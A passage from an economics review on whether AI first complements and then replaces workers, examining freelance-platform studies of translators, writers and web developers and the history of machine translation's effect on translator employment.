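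| Theory | Job volume | Pay | Entry of new workers | Speed of the turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection point | Projects rise, then fall as clients use AI instead | Price per project falls throughout; profit rises, then falls | Fixed number of workers in the model; easier entry would spread the work more thinly | Follows improvements in AI, so a large release can bring a sudden drop |
| Demand saturation | Projects keep growing; hours and employment rise, then fall | Price per project falls; no separate prediction for hourly wages | Grows with employment, then reverses | Usually slow, over decades in manufacturing; faster if prices plunge |
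| O-ring automation | Depends on demand while the job survives; drops when machines take the last tasks | Can rise under partial automation; uncertain near full automation | No direct prediction | Abrupt, because firms adopt machines in bundles |
| Expertise: AI takes simple tasks | Employment falls | Rises | Harder | No set speed; depends on which tasks AI takes and when |
| Expertise: AI takes expert tasks | Employment rises | Falls | Easier | No set speed; a later loss of simple tasks can reverse the trend |
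| Automation against capital | No prediction for an occupation; everyone stays employed in the model | Economy-wide wages rise, then fall if automation outruns capital; they may recover | No prediction for an occupation | Depends on how fast automation advances relative to capital |

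## What would show where an occupation stands

An occupation has passed an inflection point if one improvement in AI raised demand for its workers and a later improvement reduced it. A sound study finding that translators got less work after a chatbot came out would show that AI substituted for translators at that moment. It wouldn't show whether weaker AI had brought them work earlier. Gains for web developers and losses for translators don't meet the test either, because neither occupation shows both a rise and a later fall.

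### The sign-change test

The effect of an improvement in AI is the difference between actual demand and what demand would have been without it. Qiao and colleagues tried to measure this by estimating one effect for ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and an additional effect for GPT-4, a more capable model, in March 2023. For freelancers in information security, the number of jobs rose by 0.106 on the study's logarithmic scale with the first release and fell by 0.064 with the second. Relative to the comparison group, they still had more work than before ChatGPT. A single before-and-after estimate gives an increase of 0.055 and doesn't show the decline after GPT-4.

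The evidence for that turn is weak. The fall is significant only at the 10 percent level, and with 13 markets, chance could easily produce one such result. The study also leaves out November and December 2022, so its estimate of the first ChatGPT's effect is based on little more than the ten weeks between New Year and the release of GPT-4. If clients took until spring to react to the first ChatGPT, the study would count their reaction as an effect of GPT-4.

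Five verdicts cover the patterns that matter for the prediction.

| Verdict | What the evidence has to show |
|---|---|
| No visible effect | No improvement in AI has moved demand for the workers by more than the margin of error |
| Complement phase | At least one improvement has raised demand, and none has lowered it |
| Crossing | An earlier improvement raised demand, and the latest one lowered it |
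| Substitution phase | After a crossing, a further improvement lowered demand again |
| Substitution with no complement phase observed | Every improvement with a measurable effect has lowered demand |

A crossing is a provisional verdict, because a recession could also cause a single fall after a rise. A second fall makes that explanation less likely. The last verdict doesn't settle whether the prediction is right. Translators, for example, may have had a complement phase when machine translation was poor, years before most of the data begin, or they may never have had one. "No visible effect" could mean that nobody in the occupation uses AI, or that the occupation is near its peak, where the productivity and displacement effects cancel out.

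If the amount of work in an occupation fell and then rose, that would count against the prediction that AI first helps workers and then replaces them, unless the kind of work had changed in the meantime. A change from rising to falling hours could also happen because demand is saturated, so the number of projects has to fall too to show replacement.

### What each measurement can show

A platform's count of completed jobs comes closest to the quantity in Qiao and colleagues' model, but jobs can change size. Upwork (2026) reported that spending per contract in the third quarter was 9 percent higher than a year earlier, so the number of contracts could fall while clients spend as much as before. Counting hours worked avoids this problem, but hours can fall even while an occupation gains customers.

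In the model, rates and earnings can both fall while AI still complements the occupation, so a drop in either does not show that AI is replacing workers. In practice, rates can also rise while the amount of work shrinks, because if AI takes the low-priced jobs, the average price of the remaining ones is higher.

Vacancies respond early, since an employer can stop advertising jobs long before the number of staff falls. However, some vacancies never lead to a hire, and the work behind a job title can change. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used language models to list the tasks in 9.4 million US job postings and judge which of them AI could speed up. Average exposure to AI fell during 2023. From the third quarter of that year, 52 percent of the decline came from employers advertising different kinds of jobs, and 39.5 percent from changes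 to the tasks in jobs they still advertised. The number of vacancies for copywriters could therefore stay steady while their work changes greatly.

Entry into an occupation is also an early sign, but comparing the sizes of age groups can give a distorted picture of it. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) gives the example of an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. If employers hire and dismiss nobody for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds join. The older groups stay the same size, so a general hiring freeze looks as if it targeted young workers.

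Hiring rates can mislead in the other direction by hiding a fall in employment. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that the hiring rate for young workers in exposed industries had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because fewer of them were employed. A firm that hires 16 people a year into a staff of 80 has the same hiring rate as one that hires 20 into a staff of 100. Exits from freelance platforms are also hard to interpret, because a freelancer who stops taking jobs may have changed careers or found a regular client elsewhere.

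Surveys can cover work that no platform or payroll records, and respondents can say why they think it disappeared, but they may be wrong. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) cites a survey in which 47 percent of recent graduates said AI had already affected hiring in their field. Job applicants rarely know why they were rejected. Translators whose agencies now send them machine output to correct are more likely to know why their work changed, but a survey of working translators misses those who have quit.

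### Faster workers and busier occupations

As with the web designers, an occupation gains from faster work only if customers order enough additional work. A single worker can gain even if they don't, as when the only copywriter in town with a good AI tool keeps the old price and takes on more clients.

Experiments that give workers set tasks can measure how much AI raises their productivity. In one that Qiao and colleagues cite, programmers with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot built a web server 55.8 percent faster than programmers without it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put the typical productivity gain at 20 to 60 percent in controlled experiments and 15 to 30 percent in field experiments. They also report that demand for skills such as writing and translation fell by 20 to 50 percent in online labour markets.

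These findings are compatible because the experimenters decide how many tasks each participant gets, so no participant can lose a client to AI. In the inflection-point model, such an experiment measures how much AI lowers the cost of a job but not how much it lowers the market potential, and the model's prediction depends on which falls faster. A large gain may even be a bad sign for the occupation. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that some of the gains on simple tasks may come from participants who submit the AI's output unchanged, and a client could get that output without them.

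### Other causes of a rise or fall

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, when many companies had just hired heavily during the pandemic. Iscenko and Curto Millet, economists at Google, found that vacancies in the fifth of US occupations most exposed to AI peaked that March and April, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, found similar timing in unemployment insurance records and warned against treating the release as a clean natural experiment. Such a downturn could make it look as if AI first helped workers and then replaced them. If one AI model came out during the hiring boom of 2021 and a better one in late 2022, demand might rise after the first and fall after the second even if neither had any effect.

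Interest rates probably don't explain everything. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, found that more exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to interest rates. A draft presentation on the California State Senate's website compares job growth for young workers in the most and least exposed occupations. Adjusting for interest-rate sensitivity did not change the gap of 19 percent, but adjusting for college education cut it to 10 percent, so ruling out interest rates does not rule out other causes.

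A comparison group can lose work for reasons other than AI. If translators go from 10 jobs a month to 9 while construction designers go from 8 to 6, difference-in-differences shows a gain of one job for translators. Qiao and colleagues used construction designers because AI had barely touched their work, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues give construction as an example of work highly exposed to interest rates. The American Institute of Architects reported in *Architecture Billings Index (ABI)* (2023) that billings at US architecture firms fell in January 2023 for the fourth month in a row, and in *2023 Ends with Continued Weak Business Conditions for Architecture Firms* (2024) that they fell in eight months of that year.

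That decline started in October 2022, the last month of Qiao and colleagues' baseline period, so their check for earlier divergence was very unlikely to catch it. American architecture firms are only a rough guide to freelancers in more than 180 countries. But if the comparison group was shrinking, all 13 markets would look better than they were. This would barely affect how the markets rank, but it could make a loss look like a gain, and the verdicts depend on whether a market gained or lost.

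Workers who move between groups also distort the comparison. Suppose translators lose 10 of every 100 jobs to AI, then win 5 of every 100 jobs from the comparison group. The estimated loss is 5 jobs instead of 10. Freelancers do take jobs outside their main field. In Qiao and colleagues' study, only 64.5 percent of the jobs translators accepted were in translation, and 66.4 percent of the jobs construction designers accepted were in construction design.

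Data from one platform also can't show whether clients who left switched to AI or hired elsewhere. If translation agencies moved to a specialist site, the old platform's records would show translators losing work even if they were as busy as ever. Fiverr, a large freelance marketplace, had 2.4 million active buyers in the third quarter of 2026, down 25.8 percent in a year. *Fiverr International Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Edgeman, 2026) reports that the company blamed a loss of low-value work and changes in online search that bring it fewer visitors. Upwork also described disruption to traditional search. A comparison group on the same platform removes this problem only if the missing visitors would have hired from every occupation equally. They probably wouldn't have, since a person looking for a cheap logo is more likely to arrive through a search engine than a company with a long software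 project is.

### Earnings, logarithms and zeros

Researchers often take the logarithm of earnings because small differences in logarithms are roughly percentage differences. But zero has no logarithm, and the translators in Qiao and colleagues' full data had no translation job in 81 percent of the months. A common solution is to add 1 to everyone's earnings first. Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, prove that the result is then not a percentage. If AI changes how many people earn anything, the estimated effect can take any size, depending on the unit used to measure earnings.

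This is because a rise from $500 to $600 is 20% in any unit, but a rise from zero to $500 can't be expressed as a percentage. Adding 1 to both amounts makes the second rise go from 1 to 501 in dollars, but from 1 to 50,001 in cents.

For example, suppose 20 out of 100 translators find work in one month and earn $500 each. After a new AI release, 18 find work and earn $600 each. Total earnings rise 8 percent, from $10,000 to $10,800. Averaging the logarithms of earnings gives different answers.

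| Unit of earnings | Apparent change |
|---|---|
| Thousands of dollars | +0.4% |
| Dollars | −9% |
| Cents | −17% |

Here, changing the unit of measurement changes even the sign of the result. Chen and Roth repeated the analyses from ten *American Economic Review* studies that used a similar function, but multiplied each outcome by 100, as if converting dollars to cents. In five of them, the estimated effect changed by more than 100 percent.

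Qiao and colleagues report that translators' earnings fell by 29.7 percent and their number of jobs by 9.0 percent, while web developers' earnings rose by 66.5 percent and their number of jobs by 6.4 percent. If they added 1 to earnings before taking logs, as is usual, the earnings figures may mostly reflect whether freelancers found any work in a given month. The job figures aren't true percentages either, and they could be too small, because adding 1 to a count that is usually 0 or 1 shrinks the change. For professional writing, they estimate a fall of 8 percent using logged jobs per worker and 24 percent using the market's weekly total, though the two estimates also cover different periods. Jobs and earnings moved in the same direction in both translation and web development, so the direction of the changes is more reliable than their size.

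One remedy Chen and Roth suggest is Poisson regression, which can estimate the percentage change in average earnings with the zeros included. It would give the correct 8 percent in the example, but a few very high earners can dominate the result. Researchers can also report separately how many people have work and how much those people earn. The example would then show a 10 percent fall in the number of translators with work and a 20 percent rise in average earnings among those still working. That average could rise even if nobody earned more, because the translators who dropped out may have been the lowest earners.

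## Freelance markets since ChatGPT

Clients can stop hiring freelancers the same week they decide a chatbot is good enough, whereas employers have to dismiss staff or wait for them to leave. Freelance platforms also keep a record of every project, so economists looked there early for AI's effect on particular occupations. Their studies consistently find that writers and translators lost work after ChatGPT's release, but the findings on programmers conflict. Programmers matter more for the inflection-point model because, under that model, they could gain work at first and lose it later.

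### Translators and web developers

Qiao and colleagues collected the work histories of 7,181 translators, 13,230 web developers and 6,293 construction designners on one platform. They kept only those who had taken a job before November 2022, then compared the number of jobs each freelancer accepted per month in May to October 2022 and in January to October 2023. They paired each translator or web developer with a construction designer who had similar experience, prices and ratings, and left out freelancers without a close match.

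Because of this matching, the estimates for web developers describe the cheaper end of the trade. Before ChatGPT, a typical web developer on the platform charged about $1,030 per job, while a typical one in the matched sample charged about $610.

Qiao and colleagues repeated the analysis twice, once allowing each market its own trend over time and once replacing the matched pairs with a weighted mix of construction designers.

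| Method | Translators' jobs | Translators' earnings | Web developers' jobs | Web developers' earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs (main estimate) | −9.0% | −29.7% | +6.4% | +66.5% |
| Separate time trends | −6.2% | −24.2% | +4.3% | +46.5% |
| Weighted mix | −5.4% | −15.5% | +3.9% | +23.1% |

The signs stay the same, but the rise in web developers' earnings shrinks by about two thirds. These figures come from the 2023 draft. The abstract of the 2026 journal version reports the same directions but gives no percentages.

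Translators' losses grew from about 7 percent of their jobs in the first three months of 2023 to about 12 percent by the autumn, while web developers' gain was close to its full size in January and stayed there. This fits Qiao and colleagues' suggestion that clients react to AI more slowly than freelancers do. However, a sudden drop in work for construction designers would also look like a sudden gain for web developers.

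There is no count of all the jobs in either market, because each has more freelancers than the platform's search will list. The web developers' gain is an average for people already in the trade, so the total amount of web development work could still have fallen.

### Two releases in thirteen markets

To test for a sign change, Qiao and colleagues added eleven markets and estimated the effect of ChatGPT's release, then the further effect of GPT-4. The table shows both effects on jobs per freelancer, on a logarithmic scale where 0.1 is roughly 10 percent. "Weak" means the estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level, and "unclear" means it is not significant even at that level.

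| Market | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Further effect of GPT-4, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | −0.074 | −0.025 (weak) |
| Professional and business writing | −0.045 | −0.043 |
| Language tutoring and interpretation | −0.037 (unclear) | −0.044 (unclear) |
| Information security | +0.106 | −0.064 (weak) |
| Financial planning | +0.100 | −0.032 (weak) |
| Community management | +0.110 | −0.023 (unclear) |
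| Corporate and contract law | +0.126 | −0.005 (unclear) |
| Web development | +0.061 | +0.001 (unclear) |
| Game development | +0.070 | +0.026 (unclear) |
| Project management | +0.078 | +0.027 (unclear) |
| Data mining | +0.124 | +0.036 (unclear) |
| Marketing and brand strategy | +0.131 | +0.074 |
| Photography | +0.139 | +0.094 |

Four of the ten markets that gained at first later show a loss, but only the losses in information security and financial planning are statistically significant at even the 10 percent level. If GPT-4 had no effect anywhere, about half of the ten should still have a second estimate below zero. Chance alone would produce two or more falls this significant about 9 percent of the time if the markets were independent, but they aren't, because all of them are measured against the same comparison occupation.

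Qiao and colleagues put more weight on the fact that no market lost work first and gained it later, the sequence their model rules out. But only three markets lost work at first, so only three could have shown that sequence. If a coin toss decided the sign of the second effect in each market, all three would come out negative one time in eight.

The clearest result is for professional writing, which had a significant loss each time. This counts as substitution under the verdicts set out earlier, with no complement phase observed. Web development gained once, then showed no visible response to GPT-4.

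### Photographers and construction designers

Over the whole period, photographers gained more jobs than any other group, about 24 percent. Language models are little help in taking photographs, and *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) gives photography an exposure of 0.02, against 0.80 for legal translation. Construction design, the comparison occupation, also had little exposure, so job numbers in two occupations that ChatGPT barely affected diverged more than those for translators and web developers did.

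Construction designers, the comparison group, were probably losing work in 2023, as American architecture firms were. Photographers may also have had a good year for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. If photographers were the comparison group instead, the other twelve markets would all show losses, with web development down by about 14 percent. None would have gained from ChatGPT, so none could have gone from gaining to losing. Whether web developers gained or lost therefore depends on the comparison group. The calculation with photographers is rough, since each market has its own matched set of construction designers, and photography isn't obviously a better comparison.

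The pay results don't test the model well either. In the model, the price of a job falls in both phases, but a 66.5 percent rise in earnings from 6.4 percent more jobs would mean that the average job paid 56 percent more. This isn't good evidence against the model, because the earnings estimates depend too much on how the study treats months without work. Qiao and colleagues recorded prices and hourly rates and used them for matching, but their main results don't estimate how ChatGPT changed either. The model also implies that earnings fall once AI has passed the inflection point. After GPT-4, earnings fell in all four markets that turned, but none of the declines was statistically significant.

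### Four other studies

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) compared freelancers in highly affected occupations with others on Upwork. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers in proofreading, copy-editing and similar work had 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 percent less, according to WashU Olin Business School (2023). The study found similar effects on image work after DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out.

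Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, found much larger losses on a leading global platform. They counted job posts instead of completed work, and compared writing and coding with jobs that need more manual skill. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding fell by 21 percent relative to the manual jobs. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* puts the sample at 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023. Counting posts may help explain the gap between 2 percent and the 30 percent that Demirci and colleagues found for writing alone. Many posts never lead to a hire, and clients who were unsure about hiring may have been the first to try a chatbot instead.

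In *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) sorted more than three million job posts into 116 groups by the skills required. Using GPT-4o and their own corrections, they classified 12 groups as work where AI could replace the freelancer, 59 as work where it could assist and 45 as work where it would make no difference. Posts in the replaceable groups fell by 25 percent relative to those in the unaffected groups. Most of that gap came from growth in the unaffected groups, since posts in the replaceable groups fell by only 7 percent in absolute terms. The losses were concentrated in jobs lasting one to three weeks. Posts for "About Us" pages fell by 59 percent and those for translation between Western European languages by 23 percent. Demand did not change significantly overall in the groups where AI was expected to assist.

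In *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) divided 1.6 million jobs posted between September 2021 and August 2023 into 1,082 small markets. They report that, relative to markets less exposed to AI, job posts in more exposed markets fell by 22.1 percent, bids from freelancers by 16.8 percent and the value of completed contracts by 31.5 percent. These percentages are log differences, which overstate the falls; the actual fall in job posts was about 20 percent. Because bids fell less than jobs, freelancers faced more competitors for each job.

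The table puts the main estimates side by side, with Liu's figures converted to percentages.

| Study | What it counts | Comparison | Writing and translation | Software | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiao and colleagues | Jobs per freelancer | Construction designers | −8% writing, −9% translation | +6% web development | No estimate for illustration |
| Hui and colleagues | Jobs per freelancer | Less affected occupations | −2% writing | No separate estimate | Similar to writing |
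| Demirci and colleagues | Job posts | Jobs needing manual skill | −30% writing | −21% | −17% |
| Teutloff and colleagues | Job posts | 45 unaffected skill groups | −25% for all replaceable work | +24% machine learning, +179% chatbots | No separate estimate |
| Liu and colleagues | Job posts | Less exposed markets | −21% for all exposed work except programming | −18% | No significant effect |

Experience did little to protect translators. In the data from Qiao and colleagues, translators with an above-average record of past jobs lost about 14 percent of their work, while others lost about 4 percent. Web developers gained about equally whatever their experience. In a working paper, Hui and colleagues found that a record of good service did not protect freelancers, and they saw some signs that top freelancers lost the most. But Teutloff and colleagues found fewer job posts for novices in the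 kinds of work where AI assists people. Autor and Thompson's theory of expertise offers one way to reconcile these results. Once a chatbot translates well, experienced translators lose an advantage over everyone else. Where AI can't finish the job, it may do the simple parts that clients used to give to beginners.

### Why the studies disagree about software

The studies disagree partly because they define software work differently. Demand for chatbot development, which is a kind of programming, nearly tripled because of AI, while demand for some other kinds of programming fell.

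The comparison group could explain much of the rest. If web developers lost 20 percent of their jobs and construction designers, the comparison group, lost 25 percent, Qiao and colleagues' method would show a gain of nearly 7 percent for web developers, which is about what the study found. Demirci and colleagues may instead overstate AI's harm to coding work. Their data start in July 2021, during the pandemic hiring boom, so some of the decline they attribute to AI could be due to a slump in the technology industry.

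Freelancers' moves between occupations make the disagreement harder to explain. Liu and colleagues found that programming posts fell by about 18 percent but bids fell by only 8 percent, and the number of bids per job rose by about 22 percent. The extra competition came from existing freelancers moving into programming, not from new arrivals to the platform. Programming jobs paid 44 percent more on average, and ChatGPT could now write some of the code. Freelancers who had earned money on the platform before ChatGPT raised the programming content of the jobs they bid on by 11 percentage points, while those who had earned nothing moved slightly away from programming. So many new competitors should have reduced the number of jobs per web developer, but Qiao and colleagues found an increase.

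The counts of job posts are better evidence about the occupation because they don't depend on which freelancers end up in the sample. They make it doubtful that AI increased demand for software work as a whole in 2023, although some specialities clearly grew. If web development never gained from AI, a later loss would not be a shift from helping workers to replacing them.

### Web development since coding agents

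Coding agents, which write, run and correct programs with little supervision, came into wide use in 2025. They can do far more of a web developer's job than ChatGPT could in 2023. If web development was still in its complement phase in 2023, agents may well have ended it, and the number of web projects should have started to fall.

The Financial Express' *How artificial intelligence is dismantling the freelancer economy's lower rungs* cites an analysis of 2.2 million Upwork posts in which web and mobile development shrank by 13 percent in 2025. Writing fell by 32 percent, IT and networking by 27 percent, and translation by 20 percent. Legal work, data science, and sales and marketing fell by between 6 and 14 percent. Because the declines were so widespread, some of the loss in web development probably came from problems affecting Upwork as a whole, such as the disruption to online search.

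A category's share of posts is less sensitive to such general problems. Chin and colleagues, at OpenAI and Upwork, compared shares in the first half of 2026 with those in the first half of 2025. Web development had the largest fall, 1.98 percentage points, and mobile development had the largest gain, 2.27 points. Agents can write phone apps as well as websites, so better AI programming alone doesn't explain why the two moved in opposite directions. Software testing gained 0.58 points, web and mobile design lost 0.68, and small scripts and utilities lost 0.35. The combined share of these five categories fell by less than 0.2 points, so clients seem to have shifted their software posts from websites to apps and testing.

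A steady share still means fewer jobs if the total is shrinking. GigRadar (2026), a vendor that tracks Upwork, counted 448,000 jobs in the second quarter of 2026, 14.2 percent fewer than in the previous quarter. One vendor's count over a single quarter is weak evidence, and the drop may be partly seasonal. Jobs worth more than $5,000 fell most steeply, by 18.8 percent, which does not fit well with the view that AI takes only small and simple projects.

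Upwork maintains in *In-Demand Skills 2026* that "vibe coding", making software by describing it to an AI, has not replaced the need to hire freelancers for web design and development. Upwork has an interest in that conclusion, and a category can shrink by a tenth and still involve a lot of hiring. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) reports that Upwork's data also suggested vibe coding was creating demand for freelancers who are good with the tools.

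In Chin and colleagues' data, the new work came in bigger projects at about the usual rate. Within the same kind of work and the same month, fixed-price budgets were 52 percent higher for posts that involved AI. Hourly rates were only 1.5 percent higher, but freelancers hired by the hour worked 41 percent more hours in their first 90 days. Clients who posted AI work may have been more ambitious to begin with, so the figures don't show that AI made the projects bigger, though they fit the objection that the inflection-point model leaves out new tasks.

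Among these markets, web development is still the best candidate for a shift from AI helping workers to AI replacing them. It gained work in one study of 2023, changed little after GPT-4, and lost posts and share after agents arrived. But the gain and the loss were measured differently, and the gain may only reflect the choice of comparison group. Following Qiao and colleagues' web developers through 2026, with photographers and several other occupations as comparisons, would be a much stronger test.

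### When freelancers become interchangeable

Stephany (2026) argues in *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it* that the freelancers most at risk sell standard products, such as a simple logo or a routine translation. Siddiq and Zhang examined whether clients have also begun to treat the freelancers themselves as interchangeable. They followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. For each quarter, they built a statistical model that used a freelancer's self-description, credentials, reputation and hourly rate to predict how many contracts the freelancer would win. They then calculated how much each factor contributed to the prediction.

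After ChatGPT's release, self-description, credentials and reputation together became 7.8 percent less important in translation, the most exposed category, relative to work with no exposure. Price became 1.1 percent more important. Demand moved towards cheaper freelancers, so clients had probably not started to take a high price as a sign of quality. In the year to March 2026, higher-priced freelancers' advantage in demand shrank by 7.9 percent more in the most exposed work than in unexposed work.

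Over the whole period since ChatGPT's release, freelancers in the most exposed work also won 7.0 percent fewer contracts relative to those in unexposed work, and in the final year 9.6 percent fewer. The inflection-point model predicts this growing shortfall for an occupation in its substitution phase while AI keeps improving, but clients who are slow to change their habits could produce the same pattern. The true loss is probably larger, because the data leave out freelancers who had closed their accounts by March 2026. The method assumes that the effect grows linearly with exposure, so it can't show whether a particular occupation gained first and lost later.

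### Using AI while losing work to it

For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work, sixteen said it was replacing freelance work, and thirteen were in both groups. Most of the sixteen expected it to hurt others, such as beginners or people in another trade. One web developer thought AI was very bad for graphic design and content writing but said web work was still in high demand.

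Several freelancers described falling prices. One said their community had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than five dollars, but people were now charging one, two or three. That freelancer blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then template sites and AI. A marketing freelancer recalled clients who offered less, saying "I can do this with AI, too." In the inflection-point model, market potential falls because clients do the work themselves, but here a client could hire the same person for less just by threatening to do so.

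Hasan uses the term "adoption bind" for a situation in which each freelancer adopts AI to keep pace, but competitors and clients have the same tools, so the time saved leads to lower prices. Only three of the 30 interviewees described price pressure directly, and none thought their own use of AI had lowered their prices. The interviews make the mechanism plausible but don't show how common it is.

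Some freelancers have protected their income by changing trades. Among freelancers who had earned money before ChatGPT, Liu and colleagues found that those who kept relying on work exposed to AI lost 20.8 percent of their monthly income relative to those in less exposed work. Those who moved towards programming earned about 12 percent more per bid and had no significant loss of income. Mostly the more successful freelancers moved, so others might gain less from doing the same.

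Other freelancers repair what AI has made. A web developer told Hasan that clients often build 60 to 70 percent of a software project with AI, get stuck, and need a fairly senior developer for the rest. Freelancers interviewed for *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) say that clients pay less for such corrections than they used to pay for original work. Rajpal expects this work to disappear too once AI makes fewer mistakes. That hadn't yet happened to software testing on Upwork, which made up 8.7 percent of all posts in the first half of 2026, a growing share.

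## Translation

Translators have competed with computers for far longer than web developers or copywriters. In an essay for the Convoco foundation, the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey starts the history in 1954, with an experiment on an IBM 701 computer. In 1966 the US ALPAC report concluded that machine translation was too poor to use, even after human correction, and research funding largely stopped. Babel Fish brought free translation to the web in 1997, followed by Google Translate in 2006 and its phone app in 2010. Around 2016 Google switched to neural networks, which translated much better, and since late 2022 people have also used general-purpose language models.

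Most studies of ChatGPT cover one or two improvements in AI, but translators have been through several, so studying them gives a better chance of finding a period when AI helped workers, if there was one.

### Translated text and paid translation

Cheap machine translation has raised how much text people translate. Google Translate handles about a trillion words a month for more than a billion users, according to *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026). If a full-time translator gets through 50,000 words a month, the same output would take 20 million translators. Nearly all of what Google Translate handles must be text that nobody would have paid a person to translate.

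*The effect of machine translation on international trade* (Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu, 2018) found that eBay's machine translation system raised US exports on the site to Spanish-speaking Latin America by 17.5 percent. The extra sales needed no translators, but they could have led to work for them later. For example, a seller who finds customers in Mexico through a machine-translated listing might eventually pay a translator to produce a Spanish website. Machine translation increased the overall demand for translators only if this later work exceeded the work it took away.

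The best case that machine translation at first helped translators comes from Michigan Public's *If AI is so good, why are there still so many jobs*, a 2024 article by NPR's Planet Money. US jobs for translators and interpreters grew by 49.4 percent between 2008 and 2018, while free machine translation was improving. Luis von Ahn, the head of the language-learning company Duolingo, argued that people and machines together had made translation faster and cheaper, which raised demand for it. But the article attributes the growth mainly to globalisation, and jobs might have grown even faster without Google Translate.

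Industry revenue doesn't settle the question either. According to Frey, the US translation industry grew from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021, or about 1 percent a year. The 2021 figure equals almost half a million dollars for each translating or interpreting job in the country, so most of it can't have been pay for translators and interpreters.

### Google Translate and American translators

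Llanos-Paredes and Frey tried to estimate how many translator jobs there would have been without machine translation. They divided the United States into 695 local labour markets and compared those where people took up Google Translate quickly after 2010 with those where people took it up slowly. They measured use by how often people in each area searched for Google Translate. Translator job growth was lower where use rose more. Coconote's summary of the research, *AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025), reports 0.7 percentage points less job growth for each 1 percent increase in use.

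A simple comparison could mislead in either direction. A city with booming exports might search for Google Translate more and also hire more translators, which would hide some of the harm. A city short of translators for some other reason might turn to Google Translate as a result, which would exaggerate the harm. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore also used an instrumental variable, something that makes people in some places use the app more but has no other connection to translators' jobs. The resulting estimate, which relies only on the differences in use that this variable explains, was also negative. They also ran placebo regressions, which repeat the calculation where Google Translate should have had no effect, to check that the method doesn't find harm there too.

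Frey calculates from this result that the country added about 28,000 fewer jobs in the occupation between 2010 and 2023 than it otherwise would have. Slator, a news and research company that covers the language industry, reports an official count of 78,300 jobs in 2023. Frey's estimate implies that this is about a quarter lower than the roughly 106,000 there might have been without machine translation.

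*Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025), a column on the same research, describes the effect as a decline in translator employment, which is easy to misread because the national number of translators and interpreters kept growing for most of the period. Growth slowed first, and the number began to fall about a decade later. If the estimate is right, Google Translate was already substituting for translators while their numbers were still rising.

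The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Bureau Works, which sells translation software, objects that individuals search for Google Translate to read a web page, while the companies that buy most translation go through vendors and long-term contracts. Another problem with comparing local areas is that a company in Ohio can hire a translator in Texas. If machine translation encouraged companies everywhere to sell abroad and hire more translators, places with high and low use would both gain, and the comparison would not show it. It would also not show losses spread across the whole country. The estimate of 28,000 depends on these effects being small or canceling out.

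Machine translation also affected people who translate only as part of another job, such as bilingual nurses and sales clerks. Employers posted significantly fewer jobs for speakers of Spanish, Chinese, German, French or Japanese where Google Translate use was high. The drop was smaller in IT and engineering. A company that once hired a Spanish speaker partly to deal with letters from Spain may now manage without one, and a count of translators would not include that loss.

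### Vacancies and freelance contracts before ChatGPT

*Not lost in translation* (Borgonovi, Hervé and Seitz, 2023), a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), examines online vacancies for language professionals in ten countries between 2015 and 2019. Demand stayed roughly constant, even though Google and others introduced neural translation in the middle of that period. The OECD's *Bridging language barriers* (2023) concludes that advances in machine translation did not replace language professionals in those years.

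The vacancy counts are weaker evidence than they seem because they have no comparison group. Demand might otherwise have grown, as it had for years in the United States. The counts also mostly miss freelancers, since translation agencies usually send texts to translators they already work with, without advertising a job.

Yilmaz, Naumovska and Aggarwal (2024), in *AI-Driven Labor Substitution*, studied freelance translators on a large online labour market. They treated Google's switch to neural translation in 2016 and 2017 as a natural experiment and used difference-in-differences to estimate its effect. Human translation contracts fell, both across the market and for individual translators. An earlier abstract of what appears to be the same research, *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?*, reports a considerable drop for the languages the new system could translate, and a larger effect on standardised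 texts than on creative ones.

The vacancy and freelance results can both be right if employers mostly advertise staff posts for interpreters and for work that is hard to automate.

| Improvement in AI | Evidence | Demand for translators |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate app, from 2010 | US local labour markets | Lower than it would have been |
| Better machine translation, 2015 to 2019 | Vacancies in ten countries | Roughly constant, with no comparison group |
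| Google's neural translation, 2016 to 2017 | Contracts on a freelance platform | Fell |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Qiao and colleagues' freelancers | Fell |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Qiao and colleagues' freelancers | Fell slightly further, on weak evidence |

None of the measured improvements raised demand, but a complement phase could still have occurred before 2010. US employment of translators and interpreters grew from about 20,000 in 2001 to more than 50,000 in 2021, and the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* (2026) dates the steepest growth to the years before 2010. Translators were then adopting software with a "translation memory", a database of sentences they had already translated. Under the inflection-point model, such software should have raised demand, because it lowers the cost of a job but does little to help clients do without the translator. Nobody seems to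 have measured whether it did, and globalisation alone could explain the growth.

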